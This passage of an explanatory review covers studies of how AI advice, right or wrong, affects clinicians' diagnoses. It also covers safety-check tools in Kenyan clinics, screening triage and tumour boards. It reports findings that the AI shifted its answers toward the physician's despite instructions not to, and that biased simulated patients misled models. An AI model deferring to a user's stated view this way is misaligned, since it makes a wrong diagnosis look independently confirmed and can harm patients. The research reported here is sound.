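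Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Even this figure includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

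The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the experimenters introduced the errors themselves.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a paper on how AI errors reach patients, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the system's output did not significantly reduce this effect.

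A trial in ordinary practice, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), found no sign that physicians copied from PreA, a chatbot used before the specialist's consultation. A classifier trained to tell whether a physician's notes came from a consultation with PreA's help did no better than chance. The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans in the notes also did not differ significantly between consultations with and without PreA.

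The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot and the physicians mostly agreed. Researchers also can't plant errors in real patients' care to see what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

### Should clinicians record their own view first?

One proposed safeguard is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI system's. Answering first did not protect language models from wrong messages, but people might behave differently.

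In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the results and could revise.

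Looking first made the radiologists more independent. They reported 65% of the findings that the system flagged, compared with 71% in the group that saw the flags from the start. The flag itself had an effect, which is clearest near the threshold, where findings with and without a flag had similar scores:

| | Score just below 60%, no flag | Score just above 60%, flag |
|---|---|---|
| AI results visible from the start | 20% reported | 48% reported |
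| Own diagnosis first | 25% reported | 40% reported |

Being more independent is an advantage only when the system is wrong. For the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, the radiologists' accuracy was as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI results visible from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Recording a diagnosis first cost two points when the system was right and gained four when it was wrong. If w is the share of findings on which the system is wrong, the two effects balance when

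4w = 2(1 − w), so w = 1/3

The system was wrong on only about 6% of all findings, so by these figures looking first would slightly lower accuracy. The differences are within the margin of error, so the break-even point is very rough. Still, it shows why the best order depends on how reliable the system is.

Overall accuracy was 91% when clinicians saw the AI results from the start, 90% when they made their own diagnosis first, and 94% for the AI system alone. These figures are a poor measure of skill because 93% of the possible findings were absent, so someone who reported no findings would have scored 93%.

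The radiologists who looked first also made very little use of the system, changing only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses and about 5% of those on which they and the system disagreed. They were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the system. An independent first reading may protect people from wrong advice partly by making them ignore nearly all advice.

### AI as a first or second opinion

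A second opinion can have more influence when it sets out the disagreement clearly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4 to list its own diagnoses beside the physician's, mark where they differed and comment briefly on each. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians used it on up to six written cases. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as search engines, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

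| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did clearly better with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether they saw the AI first or second. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to real decisions.

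The physicians who answered first were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, so even a generally helpful second opinion can do harm.

Displaying disagreements may explain part of the contrast between the two studies, but the tasks were also very different. The trial by Everett and colleagues shows that advice from a fairly accurate system helped in both orders. They didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

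### When the AI leans towards the clinician

The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 completed cases from each group, matched so that both sets used the same patient descriptions. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. Its recommended next steps matched the physician's completely in 52% of cases, compared with 24% when it went first. The AI was sometimes influenced even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers.

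This comparison is small and not quite fair. When the AI went first, physicians could see its list and deliberately add diagnoses it had left out, which would lower the overlap. But if the AI's answers do shift towards the physician's, a wrong diagnosis can look as if a second expert had confirmed it. A safer design would send the AI the case without the physician's answers and compare the two lists afterwards.

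Patients can also mislead an AI system. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) turned 1,273 medical exam questions into simulated consultations with six models. Each model's accuracy when talking with a neutral patient was within six percentage points of its accuracy when reading the whole case at once. All six models became markedly less accurate when the simulated patient pushed a biased view of the illness.

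False details in the notes are a related problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that made-up clinical facts can substantially change a model's output. A model that works only from the notes can't check them by examining the patient, just as the calculator that received the wrong revenue figure couldn't check it against the filing.

### AI as a later safety check

An AI system can also check a clinician's decisions. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reviews the visit so far. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer may ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who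 must acknowledge it before continuing but still makes the final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda chose when to run the check. Penda first tried running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Penda therefore moved the check to the moment when the officer leaves a field in the record. An earlier version that ran only on request was used in about 60% of visits.

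In early tests, red alerts appeared too often when details of a patient's history were missing, so Penda relaxed the rule for history to keep officers from starting to ignore the alerts. It kept a strict rule for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because later decisions depend on them.

Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounts to one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 14. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, because the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

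*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that looked at patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The checking model was still GPT-4o, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

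Expert reviewers again preferred the records written with the tool. The odds of their rating a diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Antibiotic prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure didn't clearly change.

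Records can contain fewer errors without patients clearly benefiting. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a useful check had few failures to prevent. The tool may also have improved the records more than the care. An officer who adds a missing detail after an alert may look more careful to a reviewer without treating the patient differently.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) relies less on written records. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic also examined and treated the same patient, then assessed the plans without knowing which one was AI-assisted. Laboratory tests provided a further comparison.

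### Alerts that clinicians don't follow

In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

A more accurate model would not fix this by itself, since most of the advice was already good. These figures also cover only the problems that GPT-4o flagged, so researchers would need to know how many errors it missed to estimate the repair rate of the whole check.

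Clinicians also let some of the AI's own errors through. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 patient encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics, in which reviewers judged that a language model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Of these, 67 appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out about 42%. In 118 encounters, an existing risk disappeared completely. Subtracting one number from the other doesn't give the net effect, because the errors may have differed in severity.

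### When an AI score decides who looks

In breast screening, an AI system can also act as a filter. Where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a risk score can send low-risk scans to one radiologist and the rest to two. If a scan with cancer gets a low score, whether the cancer is detected depends on whether anyone still reads the scan and what that person knows about the score.

In an invented example, a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer. The AI system gives a low score to 90,000 scans, including 60 from women with cancer. Suppose a radiologist who doesn't see the score finds 71% of those 60 cancers, and one who sees it finds 39%. These are the sensitivities from the experiment with unmarked cancers.

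| Who reads the low-score scans | Cancers found, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| One radiologist who sees the score | 23 |
| One radiologist who does not see the score | 43 |
| Two radiologists whose errors are independent | 55 |

If nobody reads these scans, no later step can recover the missed cancers, just as a cascade classifier can't recover a face it has rejected. With one reader for low scores and two for the rest, the programme needs 110,000 readings instead of 200,000. In this example, the programme misses 12 cancers because of that reduction if the single reader doesn't see the score, and 32 if the reader does.

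The figure for two radiologists is optimistic, because two people tend to miss some of the same cancers. It also assumes that the second radiologist doesn't know the first one's verdict. A radiologist who knows that a colleague found nothing may look less carefully and so add fewer than 12 cancers. Cancers with low AI scores may also be unusually hard for people to spot, which would lower every figure except the zero.

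The total number of cancers found can hide such losses. If the programme uses the time it saves to read high-score scans more carefully, it may find more cancers overall while missing more of those in low-score scans. A missed cancer may be found only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening, so a trial has to follow participants long enough to count these cases.

### Where clinical studies have measured propagation

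Many papers describe how errors pass through a clinical workflow, but fewer measure it. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide radiology into nine dependent stages, from ordering a scan to following up with the patient. They argue that inefficiencies at early stages may affect later ones. This is plausible, since a radiologist can't find a tumour in a scan of the wrong part of the body. But most of the research they review concerns image analysis and reporting, and they list each study under one main stage. Such studies can show whether a tool works at its own stage, but usually not how its errors affect the next one.

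In *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) list 29 possible sources of bias across five steps in building an AI system, from data collection to deployment. For example, if a hospital has been less willing to admit some groups of patients to intensive care, a model trained on its past admissions would learn the same bias. The list helps developers decide where to look for bias, but it doesn't measure how much of each bias reaches the final result.

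Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace an error through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI system's output, the clinician's response, the resulting decision, and harm to the patient. Experiments have measured how AI output affects clinicians' answers, and the Kenyan review measured how often harmful advice reached the record. The last link, from the decision to patient harm, is the least certain. Of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, 16% described actual harm. The reports don't show how often the devices were used safely, and they rarely separate the AI's role from that of other equipment or the user.

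### Which protections have trial evidence?

The best-supported protection considered here is a later check, which improved clinicians' records in a randomised trial in real clinics. It is still unclear whether such a check also improves patients' health.

Evidence for an independent first reading is mixed. Reading first reduced radiologists' agreement with the AI system but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with non-experts. Making a prediction first slightly improved accuracy in one, made no difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. An independent reading probably makes most sense when the AI system is often wrong or clinicians are skilled enough to do well without it.

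Blinding a later stage to an earlier verdict has less direct support. The triage study suggests that hiding a diagnosis could help, but it didn't test this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI gave more independent answers when it hadn't seen the physician's, although physicians' overall scores didn't differ significantly by whether they or the AI answered first. Blinding also removes useful information, so a later step has to combine the separate judgments.

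In a study of cancer care in Ukraine, a board of specialists and an AI system each proposed a diagnosis and treatment plan for the same patient (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026, *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*). If the two disagreed, the board met again to decide. The table shows how often doctors changed the diagnosis or treatment plan within six months.

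| Who decided | Patients | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 226 | 28.1% |
| AI alone | 206 | 24.3% |
| Board and AI, with a second meeting if they disagreed | 147 | 14.7% |

The result is promising, but Ivashchuk and Hovornyan don't report assigning patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some plans may also have changed because the patient's condition changed, rather than to correct an error. No board met twice without the AI, so the second discussion may have helped more than the AI did.
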